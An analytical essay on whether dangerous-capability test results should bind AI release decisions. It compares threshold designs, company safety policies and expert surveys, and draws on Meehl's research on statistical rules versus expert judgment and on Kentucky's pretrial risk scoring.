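# Whether dangerous-capability evaluation results should bind AI release decisions

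## Capability thresholds and four degrees of binding force

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or launching a cyberattack on a power grid. Companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before release and compare the results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability, fixed in advance, at which the company's own policy or a law requires some response. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At least twelve had published or announced theirs by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a government-backed expert review of AI risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*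 (2026) describes the promises in these policies as if-then commitments, meaning that the company takes a certain step if a model reaches a certain level.

The dispute is over how strictly a result over the threshold should determine the release decision, which is the choice to make a model available outside the developer fully, in a restricted form or not at all. The result could settle that choice, or it could be one of several documents the decision-maker considers, and many arrangements fall between the two.

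### From test to release

A hypothetical case shows where a company has to make decisions. The company has trained a model, Heron, and its policy requires a response if Heron could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy used nearly the same wording. It is one of twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Nobody can test for this capability directly, so the company's biologists choose a substitute, a hundred problems in which the model must find what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. They write down beforehand that 60 correct answers will count as crossing the threshold.

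The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try to get a model to show its full ability during a test. They undo Heron's training to refuse dangerous questions, give it software tools, and try many ways of wording the problems. Heron gets 68 of them right. METR warns that without elicitation, a test may significantly understate what a model can do, and an attacker may later find the prompt or tool that the evaluators missed.

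The company now chooses safeguards, the measures that reduce the harm a capable model can do. It can train Heron to refuse requests, monitor what users ask, restrict access to people it has vetted, and guard the model's weights, the file of numbers that would let a thief run Heron without any of these protections. Testers attack the safeguards, and staff then write up the risk that remains, sometimes as a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. An internal safety group makes a recommendation, and an executive decides. OpenAI, for example, divides the path into research, use by its own employees and release to outsiders, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

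Somebody therefore has to judge both whether Heron has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Crossing a threshold seldom means a ban. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its model Astra had met the company's highest threshold for cyber capability, and the company responded with stronger safeguards for the release.

### What a threshold can measure

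Heron's threshold concerns what the model can do. Regulators also use compute thresholds, which are based on the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Anyone with the training records can check that number, but it is a weak indicator of danger. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that a small model may have harmful abilities while many large ones have only benign ones. It therefore treats compute thresholds as a first filter.

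Risk thresholds, at the other end, limit the likelihood and severity of harm rather than what the model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected examples from older industries in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. American aviation regulators want any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to have a probability below one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

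Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies also define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model. Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold requires a risk model, which describes how a model's capabilities could lead to harm. In a simple example with invented numbers, a company accepts an added risk *r* of one in 10,000 per year that somebody carries out a mass-casualty biological attack. People with modest training make *a* attempts per year, and the model raises each attempt's chance of success by *u*. The added risk is roughly *a* × *u*, so *u* must not exceed *r*/*a*. With one attempt every five years, *a* is 0.2 and the model may raise the chance of success by at most one in 2,000. The company's biologists then estimate what level of skill at laboratory problems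 would give that much help, and set the capability threshold at that level.

The weakness of this calculation is that it depends on an uncertain estimate. If attempts are ten times as frequent as the analysts believed, the permissible help shrinks to one in 20,000. This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to "inform, but not determine" decisions. Such numbers are hard to estimate because there are few past incidents, and because companies know what their models can do while governments know who might want a weapon. A test score is much less uncertain, but a company that follows the recommendation still has to make the uncertain estimate, only earlier, when no particular release depends on it.

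Setting the limit beforehand has some value of its own. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable after the fact, as Koessler and colleagues observe, and a fixed limit prevents them from arguing that it is. But they still have an incentive to bias the estimate, because a company that cannot move the limit can still produce a lower number. The same worry applies to Heron. The more firmly the threshold of 60 binds, the more the company gains from an evaluation team that does not try very hard.

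Capability thresholds have become the most common type, and the Frontier Model Forum calls them an effective compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. The Forum's view should not count as a second, independent opinion, because its brief takes its account of risk thresholds largely from Koessler and colleagues, whom it cites.

### Four degrees of force

None of this settles what the 68 does. Suppose, to keep the matter simple, that the response in the company's policy is to withhold Heron from the public. The policy could then give the threshold any of four degrees of force:

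- Advisory: the chief executive must consider the 68 but may set it aside freely. She can release Heron the same afternoon and owes nobody an explanation.
- Presumptive: Heron stays inside the company unless she records her reasons for releasing it, in a form that someone else can review.
- Mandatory with listed exceptions: Heron stays inside unless the case fits an exception that the policy names beforehand, for instance supply to a government laboratory that works on vaccines.
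- Mandatory without exceptions: Heron stays inside, whatever anyone argues.

An override is a decision that goes against what the threshold recommends (courts applying similar guidelines call this a departure). The last degree allows no overrides because it is a mechanical rule, a fixed procedure that turns data into a decision without case-by-case judgment.

The four degrees differ most clearly when something happens that nobody foresaw when drafting the policy. Suppose an engineer discovers, a week after the test, that 25 of the hundred problems were in Heron's training data, along with their answers. Heron got all 25 right. On the other 75 it got 43, or 57 per cent, which is under the line. With an advisory threshold, the chief executive can discount the test. With a presumptive one, she records the discovery, and a reviewer can check whether the 25 problems really leaked or the engineer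 was looking for an excuse. With listed exceptions, the outcome depends on whether the list covers leaked test problems. Under a rule without exceptions, Heron stays unreleased for a reason everyone involved knows is bad, at least until the policy allows a new test. If the policy allows unlimited new tests, staff can keep testing until a score comes in under 60, so even this strictest rule hardly binds the company.

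The wording of real policies makes their degree of binding force harder to determine. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the criticism that companies define their thresholds too loosely for them to work as triggers. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable observers could interpret differently. If the people who want to release a model also decide what "meaningfully" means, a mandatory threshold can be close to advisory in practice. Numerical thresholds leave less room for interpretation. Elon Musk's company xAI allows deployment only if its model answers fewer than one in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. However, that figure measures how reliably the model refuses, not what it could do if it complied.

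Developers can also exercise discretion when they judge whether safeguards are adequate. Amazon promises not to deploy a model over its threshold if its safeguards are "unable to appropriately mitigate the risks". This rule is mandatory in form, but Amazon's senior leadership reviews the safeguards and makes the go/no-go decision. Even with a strict trigger, the deployment decision is therefore fairly discretionary. This is why some people want red lines, thresholds that a model must not cross whatever the safeguards. A mandatory threshold without exceptions is a red line only if crossing it requires the developer to withhold the model, and is weaker if the developer only has to add safeguards.

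### Blocking a release and permitting one

People discussing thresholds often conflate whether a bad result must stop a release with whether a good result is enough to permit one. If the threshold is 60, for example, a blocking rule makes a score under 60 necessary for release, while a permitting rule makes it sufficient. A company can adopt either rule without the other.

If Heron had scored 41, a blocking rule alone would not decide whether to release it. Staff who knew that the evaluators had only three days with the model could still hold it back. Under a permitting rule, the score would settle the decision and Heron would be released.

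The evidence for the two rules is not equally good. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 policy that it regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. If that is right, a high score shows that the model has the ability, unless the test problems leaked, whereas a low score shows only that nobody has found the ability yet. A high score may still overstate the danger, because a model that repairs a hundred written protocols may be less useful to someone with poor laboratory skills and equipment. That problem concerns whether the biologists chose the right proxy, and it does not make a low score more trustworthy.

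Permitting rules still have some merit. A developer that passes a known test can be sure it has met the requirement, and a regulator cannot keep asking for more studies. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has adopted a presumptive rule of this kind. If one of its models does worse on the relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. By contrast, developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, and nothing in that clause makes a low score sufficient by itself.

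Many results don't fall clearly on either side of a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further tests would show a crossing. Sampling error alone can produce this uncertainty. If the hundred problems are a random sample of all such problems, a score of 57 has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so Heron's true level might be 50 or 65. A policy has to settle in advance whether an uncertain result counts as a crossing. If "cannot rule out" counts, the working threshold drops from 60 to about 50, which makes the rule much stricter even though the stated threshold is unchanged.

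### Whom a threshold binds, and who enforces it

The degree of force also does not determine whom a threshold binds. It may bind the staff who prepare a release, the chief executive who approves it, or the board above both. In the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, the company does not deploy a model above its High threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes all final decisions and may accept any remaining risk. Such a threshold binds the staff more than the chief executive. Microsoft also leaves the final decision to executives, while Naver, a South Korean company, leaves it to the board or the board's risk committee.

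Enforcement is a separate matter, and it can fall to the company itself, a regulator or a court. A company that enforces its own rule can also change it, and all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. Some of their wording is already out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists Anthropic's policy at version 3.1, and Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. A law can change who enforces a threshold without changing the threshold itself. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Koessler and colleagues suggest an intermediate arrangement in which crossing a threshold obliges the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might then have a veto or have to give permission.

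The policies are more alike in the topics they cover than in how strongly they bind. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability. Nine contain capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment, but those conditions differ in strength. Microsoft undertakes to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, while Naver concedes only that "in theory" there may be cases where it should not deploy a system.

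Experts in one survey mostly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people in autumn 2024, many of them from an OECD network of policy specialists, and 166 took part. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), having companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Having governments alone set them scored −0.42. Respondents preferred panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08), and they wanted accredited third parties to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold (1.28). The statement that government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds scored 1.46, though Schuett and colleagues caution that some respondents may have read it as a description of thresholds rather than a call for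 legal powers. They also note that they did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and that their questions may have implied that they are.

The answers on binding force are less uniform. Respondents agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if a model crosses a red line (average 1.27). They agreed less strongly that it should pause if a model crosses a capability threshold and the company has no adequate safeguards (0.83). The average was 0.00 for a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds a risk threshold, which Schuett and colleagues attribute mainly to the unreliability of current risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues give the same reason for their reluctance about such a rule, though Schuett is an author of both papers.

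## Statistical rules against expert judgment: the Meehl research

Under a strict threshold, a decision follows a rule written in advance rather than the judgment of people who know the case. Psychologists have studied for a century whether this makes decisions better or worse, mostly in fields where the outcome becomes known within a few years, such as parole, medicine and university admissions. The best-known statement of the question is *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota.

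### What Meehl asked

Meehl asked whether expert judgment or a formula more accurately predicts what an individual will do, such as whether a prisoner will offend again if paroled or a patient will attempt suicide if sent home from the hospital. A clinician can make the prediction by reading the file and thinking about it, perhaps after talking with colleagues. Alternatively, someone can put the same facts into a formula and read off the answer.

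*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reconstructs three conditions that narrow Meehl's comparison of clinicians with statistical formulas. The possible outcomes must form a short list, often just yes and no. Meehl considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions. The clinician and the formula must have the same data. Success is measured by accuracy over many cases, so a correct diagnosis counts the same whether it came from skill or luck.

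The condition about data separates the facts from the method of combining them. A psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn can go into a formula as a rating, and a psychologist can weigh a set of test scores informally. If one method uses better facts, a comparison cannot show whether it also combines them better.

In this literature, clinical judgment means an expert's informal weighing of the facts of a case. The expert can be in any field, so the term covers loan officers and admissions committees as well as doctors. The alternative is a mechanical rule, such as a threshold that allows no overrides. Recht distinguishes mechanical rules in general from actuarial rules, which are built from the recorded outcomes of past cases. The income limit for a tax credit is mechanical because officials apply it without judgment, but it is not actuarial because it is not based on how earlier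 applicants turned out. Meehl's thesis was that, under the conditions above, actuarial rules would never do worse than clinical judgment.

### Burgess's parolees and the later comparisons

The earliest study Meehl found came from Illinois, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the state parole board in the 1920s. Burgess chose 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, type of offence, whether he had offended before and whether he had ever held a job, and gave him one point for each fact in his favour. The totals separated the men very well at the extremes. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

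Prison psychiatrists had sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. Recht gives the results for two of the psychiatrists. One was right 85 per cent of the time when predicting that a man would keep to his parole and 30 per cent of the time when predicting a violation. The other was right 80 and 51 per cent of the time. A simple cut-off at ten points was right 86 per cent of the time when predicting success and 51 per cent when predicting a violation. It also gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists had left many undecided.

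Accounts of this study differ. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe a sample of 3,000 men from three prisons, with three psychiatrists, and trace the figure of 1,000 men, which Recht repeats, to a slip in Meehl's book. They also report that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. On either account the tally did at least about as well overall, though nearly half of the men it classed as likely violators did not violate parole.

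Later studies gave the experts a bigger advantage. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only a student's aptitude score and high-school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the equation did, but for men their predictions explained 8 percentage points less of the variance in grades.

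A 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia shows that a formula can also use impressionistic observations. Wittman's scale had 30 items, some of which were highly speculative judgments by the psychiatrists, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who went into remission and 85 per cent of those who did not improve. The psychiatric staff, judging at a case conference, correctly identified 52 and 49 per cent, even though staff also rated the outcomes afterwards, which probably made their predictions look more accurate. The observations were largely the psychiatrists' own, but the psychiatrists were much worse than the scale at combining them.

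By the 1990s there were enough such studies for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many results. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, collected 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary, 64 studies (47 per cent) favoured the mechanical method, 64 (47 per cent) showed roughly equal accuracy and 8 (6 per cent) favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring one side only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Recht gives the margin as five percentage points, which is too small for results near the middle of the scale. Depending on the analysis, Grove and colleagues found the mechanical method clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of studies.

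Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) obtained similar results in a second meta-analysis, which covered 56 years of research on mental health practitioners. In their most stringent sample of 48 comparisons, statistical methods were 13 per cent more accurate. According to Recht, 52 per cent of these comparisons favoured the statistical method, 38 per cent showed comparable performance and 10 per cent favoured the clinician. The two meta-analyses draw on overlapping literatures, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the evidence were separate.

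Grove and Meehl suggest crediting the many ties to the formula, because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula. For someone deciding whether to bind an expert to a rule, however, a tie means only that the rule would be no less accurate, so the choice depends on other considerations. Most of the studies gave the clinician more information than the formula, and none gave the clinician less. This biases the count in the clinician's favour and makes the mechanical method's 64 wins hard to explain away. More experience and training made little difference to how the clinicians fared.

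Formulas that outperformed experts were not necessarily accurate. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study of parole in Pennsylvania, in which about a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year. The parole board relied on the recommendations of interviewers, who had rated each man's prospects, but none of their ratings correlated with the outcomes at more than 0.06. A formula using three facts (type of offence, number of convictions and breaches of prison rules) reached a correlation of 0.22, which was clearly better but still accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

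### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that Meehl's result follows almost by definition from how Meehl set up the comparison. The argument is standard in decision theory.

Suppose a parole board records two facts about each prisoner: whether this is his first offence and whether he has a job waiting. These facts divide the prisoners into four groups. A forecaster gives each prisoner a probability *p* of violating parole. The outcome *y* is 1 if he violates and 0 if he does not, and a scoring function S(*p*, *y*) measures how good the forecast was. The forecaster's overall score is the average across all prisoners.

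The forecaster has only the recorded data, so two men in the same group must get the same forecast. This makes it possible to calculate the average group by group. Let *q* be the share of a group who violated. The average score within the group is then

*q* × S(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × S(*p*, 0)

and the overall average weights each group by its size. Once somebody has chosen S, the only thing left in this expression that the forecaster needs to know is *q*. It makes no difference how the forecaster arrives at *p*, by long experience or by arithmetic. The best forecast for a group depends on the group's outcome rate and on nothing else.

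A common scoring function is the Brier score, the squared difference (*p* − *y*)², where lower is better. Putting it into the expression above gives *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster cannot control the second term. The first is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is the group's outcome rate. The table applies this to 100 invented prisoners and compares the best forecasts with those of an experienced board member.

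| Group | Men | Violated | Rate *q* | Board member's forecast | Board member's Brier score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First offence, job waiting | 40 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| First offence, no job | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Repeat offence, job waiting | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Repeat offence, no job | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
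| All | 100 | 32 | | | 0.182 | 0.168 |

The board member ranks the groups sensibly but still does worse than the statistical rule, because she is a little too harsh on the worst group and misjudges two others. She could have matched the rule only by forecasting each group's actual rate.

She might reply that she does not treat all the men in a group alike. Suppose that among the 20 repeat offenders with jobs, she gives ten men a forecast of 0.20 and the other ten 0.60. If her division is unrelated to who violates, four men in each set of ten will violate, and her score for the group worsens from 0.25 to 0.28. If she has noticed something real, so that two of the first ten violate and six of the second, her score improves to 0.20. Her discretion therefore helps only if she knows something that is not in the recorded data, and Meehl's question assumes she does not.

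The derivation establishes only that the ideal forecast is a statistical quantity. The rates in the table are known only afterwards, so a real formula has to use the rates of earlier prisoners, and Recht is explicit that this works only if the new cases resemble the old ones. Simply counting rates also doesn't work when there are many facts. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million combinations, and he had at most a few thousand men. Whether a given formula comes closer to the ideal forecast than a given expert is an empirical question, so the meta-analyses are still necessary.

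The choice of scoring function also matters a good deal. Suppose the board regards a violation by a released man as three times as bad as keeping in prison a man who would have behaved. If the lesser error counts as 1, the average harm from releasing a man from a group with violation rate *q* is 3*q*, and the average harm from keeping him is 1 − *q*, so the board should keep him if *q* is above 0.25. It would keep 60 of the 100 men in the table. If it regarded both errors as equally bad, the cut-off would be 0.50 and it would keep 20, even though the data are the same. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the standard of evaluation determines the best decision procedure.

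### Broken legs and other reasons to override

Meehl thought clinicians could sometimes know better than an actuarial table. In his example, the table gives a 90 per cent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero. In a broken-leg case, a rare fact outside the rule's data plainly justifies setting the rule aside. Such cases are the best argument for allowing overrides.

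Meehl replied that one can check a clinician's claim to have spotted a broken leg, and that in this sense "always the actuary will have the final word". If a clinician says "this one is different" a hundred times, somebody can count how often he was right and how often the table would have been. If the table did better on those cases, everyone should ignore him.

This test is demanding. If a rule gives correct yes-or-no predictions in 90 of 100 cases, an expert who overrides ten predictions at random will, on average, correct one error and introduce nine, so accuracy falls to 82 per cent. To improve on the rule, the expert has to find cases in which it is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong only a tenth of the time overall. A broken leg easily passes this test. A vague feeling that a prisoner has changed probably does not, unless the expert can point to a record of being right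 about such changes.

Grove and Meehl reject the proposal to use both methods, arguing that this is impossible when the two disagree, which is when the choice of method matters. If the equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do badly, the school must either admit him or reject him. An advisory threshold leaves the decision-maker to resolve such conflicts, and she may favour her own opinion every time.

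Dawes and colleagues, who had reviewed the wider literature in *Science* in 1989, report that experts who could see a formula's answer and depart from it did worse than the formula alone in the few contexts researchers had studied. Lewis Goldberg, for example, gave clinicians a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis using a patient's personality test profile. The rule was about 70 per cent accurate, and the clinicians' judgments were less valid than the rule, even though they had it in front of them.

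Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) ran a parallel study about baseball. Participants picked winners of the National League's Most Valuable Player award from between 1940 and 1961, and the researchers told them, correctly, that the candidate whose team had finished higher won 70 per cent of the time. Following this rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers. Participants who knew little about baseball averaged fewer than 14, and those who knew a lot did even worse. The less knowledgeable group reported using the rule more often, which apparently explains why they did better.

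These experiments do not settle whether experts should be able to override a statistical rule. Dawes and colleagues themselves regret that researchers had studied so few contexts. Participants in the baseball study bore no responsibility for the result and did not have to write down their reasons for a reviewer. The tasks also included few facts as decisive as a broken leg. Evidence from working courts, where judges may override a risk score, applies more closely to a presumptive threshold.

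Dawes found another kind of evidence while serving on a graduate admissions committee at the University of Oregon. A formula based on grades and test scores could have eliminated 55 per cent of the applicants the committee had rejected, without losing any it had accepted. The committee adopted the formula as a first screen. The following year, Dawes secretly let through any applicant below the cutoff who seemed to have a special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, since for each one there was an applicant above the cutoff with a comparable strength. This suggests that true exceptions were rarer than they seemed, but it shows only that the screen agreed with the committee, because nobody learned how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

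### Why crude rules do well

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models* (1979), Dawes argued that improper linear models predict well, often better than experts. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit recorded outcomes. In an improper one, somebody has chosen the weights another way, for example by making them all equal, as Burgess did. The case for using rules would be much weaker if good ones required large samples and careful fitting, since many organisations have neither.

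The main reason is that the exact weights seldom matter much. Suppose two facts, measured on the same scale, correlate at 0.5, as school grades and aptitude scores might. If the best-fitting formula counts the first fact twice as heavily as the second, and a crude formula counts them equally, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.98, so they put people in nearly the same order. Even if the best formula counted the first fact three times as heavily, the correlation would be 0.96. The direction of a weight matters far more. Mistakenly counting the second fact against people in the two-to-one formula would lower the correlation with the correct score to 0.65.

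Experts usually know which facts are relevant and in which direction each one points, and a crude formula needs little more than that. They are bad at applying this knowledge consistently from case to case. Dawes and colleagues describe research that splits a judge's predictions into a part that a weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, a random part, and a stable remainder that presumably reflects intuition about patterns. Only the first part correlates with what actually happens. In a study of patients with Hodgkin's disease by Einhorn (1972), pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings had a modest one.

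Grove and Meehl report that fitted weights gave the best results in their meta-analysis and unweighted sums did less well. But they point out that an unweighted sum can be the safer choice when someone applies a formula developed in one population to another, because the fitted weights may no longer be right.

Dawes's result narrows the gap between mechanical and actuarial rules, because it shows that a rule may be good even if experts pick the variables and guess the weights before there are any outcomes to fit. Grove and Meehl's category of mechanical prediction includes even an arbitrary cut-off on a single variable, but in every study they counted, researchers could check the rule against outcomes afterwards. If nobody has checked a mechanical rule, as with Heron's cut-off of 60 correct answers, the fact that it is mechanical is no evidence of whether it is good or bad.

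### Where experts hold their own, and where rules go stale

The evidence in medicine is less one-sided than the totals suggest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared doctors with formulas for diagnosis and found that the formulas were rarely superior in the limited number of studies available. Typically, one method ruled out disease in more patients while the other missed fewer cases, probably because doctors and formulas had different thresholds for calling a result positive. If so, they may distinguish sick patients from healthy ones equally well, and the better method for a given disease depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

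Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that doctors predicted better than statistical rules in some medical studies, and they attribute this to the doctors' extra information. In one study, a critical care specialist predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialist had examined the patients and taken their histories. Dawes and colleagues recommend adding such observations to the formula, and they note that a later version, APACHE-III, outperformed clinical judgment.

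This is a fair defence of Meehl's thesis, which assumes that the expert and the formula have the same data. It is less helpful to a hospital that must decide today whether its doctors may overrule its current formula. The doctors have the extra information, and adding it to the formula may take years. For this reason, Blattberg and Hoch (1990), who studied business forecasts, recommended giving the model and the manager equal weight. But extra information often fails to help. Sarbin's counsellors and the interviewers in Pennsylvania had plenty of it. The eight studies that favoured clinicians in the larger meta-analysis also have no obvious common feature that an organisation could use to predict where its experts will do better. Grove and Meehl think that chance and extra information together probably explain those results.

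Formulas also become outdated, which Recht regards as the most worrying practical problem, since the population can change faster than anyone updates the rule. Technology companies therefore retrain their prediction systems constantly, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Dawes and colleagues reply that people can revise a formula systematically as new outcomes come in, and that experts seldom get comparable feedback. Few clinical psychologists check what became of their patients years later, and those who do are likely to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were.

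The reply is convincing where outcomes arrive quickly and somebody records them. It is much weaker where outcomes are rare or slow, because then nobody can tell that the formula has deteriorated. Experts are not obviously better off in that situation. Recht observes that if new cases have outcomes completely different from past ones, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them well. An expert may notice that the situation has changed without knowing what will happen instead.

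Grove and Meehl discuss the related worry that a formula from one clinic may fail in another. They argue that if a formula was 20 per cent more accurate than clinicians in several studies, it would still be ahead after losing 10 per cent in a new setting, provided there is no positive reason to think that the new patients are extremely unlike the old ones.

### What an average leaves out

Other critics accept the accuracy figures but deny that they should decide the matter. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. He will either reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life.

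Grove and Meehl answer with a thought experiment. A dictator makes a prisoner play one round of Russian roulette with his choice of two revolvers, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and one with five. There is no series of games to average over, yet the prisoner would be foolish not to care which revolver he picks. So group frequencies can guide a single choice. They concede that a real difficulty remains, which does not arise with the revolvers. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and it is not always clear which group to use.

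The harder issue is what the score includes. Recht points out that a doctor or a trial judge often considers benefits that no actuarial evaluation measures, and that a person affected by a decision cares more about its effect on him than about the average. The parole board example shows that a rule can incorporate some values if somebody states them beforehand as relative weights. Others are hard to express this way. A prisoner may have a claim to a hearing and to reasons he can understand, even if hearings make the predictions slightly worse.

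The choice of what to predict also involves values. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, a critical history of the parole formulas of the 1920s, argues that they grew out of a theory that attributed crime to the inherent defects of certain groups and played down social causes. That theory favoured locking people up before they could offend. Burgess himself, according to Recht, hoped that his tally would make parole more liberal and less political. The origins of a method do not show that its predictions are inaccurate, and one can accept every figure in the meta-analyses while rejecting preventive confinement. But a board that adopts a formula for predicting violations has already decided that the risk of violation should determine who stays in prison, and measuring the formula's accuracy cannot show whether that decision is right.

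Binding rules can also change the experts who work under them. Recht warns that practitioners who spend their time deferring to a formula may lose their expertise and become complacent. He raises this as a concern about widespread automation and does not measure it. If he is right, routine use of a rule may weaken the skill experts need to override it in broken-leg cases. Comparisons made while clinicians were still practising that skill would not reveal the loss.

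## Pretrial release in Kentucky and New Jersey: judges who may override a risk score

Much of the evidence on experts who see a statistical score and may override it comes from American bail courts. These decisions have real consequences for judges, who may be named in the newspaper if someone they release commits a robbery. Some states also require judges to explain in writing why they departed from the score's recommendation, which makes the score something like a presumptive threshold.

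The judge decides on release soon after the arrest. She can release the defendant on recognizance, meaning his promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which costs him money only if he fails to appear. She can add conditions such as supervision or drug tests. She can also set money bail, which keeps him in jail unless he can pay.

### How Kentucky scores a defendant

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve questions the state used from March 2011 to July 2013.

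| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address, or under a year in the area | 2 |
| Active warrant for missing court, or an earlier failure to appear | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
| Current charge is a felony in one of the three most serious classes below capital offences | 1 |
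| Earlier failure to appear on a criminal traffic charge | 1 |
| Earlier felony convictions | 1 |
| Earlier convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A man with a pending case, a history of drug abuse, some old misdemeanours and no settled address would score 13, which is moderate. One old felony conviction would raise his score to 14, which is high. Judges saw only the label, so they could not see that these two scores were a single point apart, or tell a score of 6 from a score of 13.

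Until June 2011, Kentucky judges decided for themselves what should follow from a defendant's predicted risk. The legislature then made release the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Under the section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes headed *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), if a defendant poses a low risk, "the court shall order the defendant released" on recognizance or an unsecured bond. The same applies to moderate risk, except that the judge must also consider measures such as GPS monitoring.

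The 2011 default is less binding than the word "shall" suggests, because the text does not mention the score and leaves the court to determine whether a defendant poses a low or moderate risk. A judge who thought a defendant dangerous could therefore find that the default did not apply. The version of the Kentucky Revised Statutes current in January 2025 does mention the score, but its wording makes the score an advisory threshold, since it says only that the court "shall consider the pretrial risk assessment" together with other factors.

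The duty to give reasons is also narrow. Subsection (4) gives defendants who are in jail because they could not pay bail a credit of $100 towards it for each day they spend there. A court that refuses release under this subsection "shall document the reasons for denying the release in a written order". But the section does not require a judge to explain why she set money bail for a low-risk defendant.

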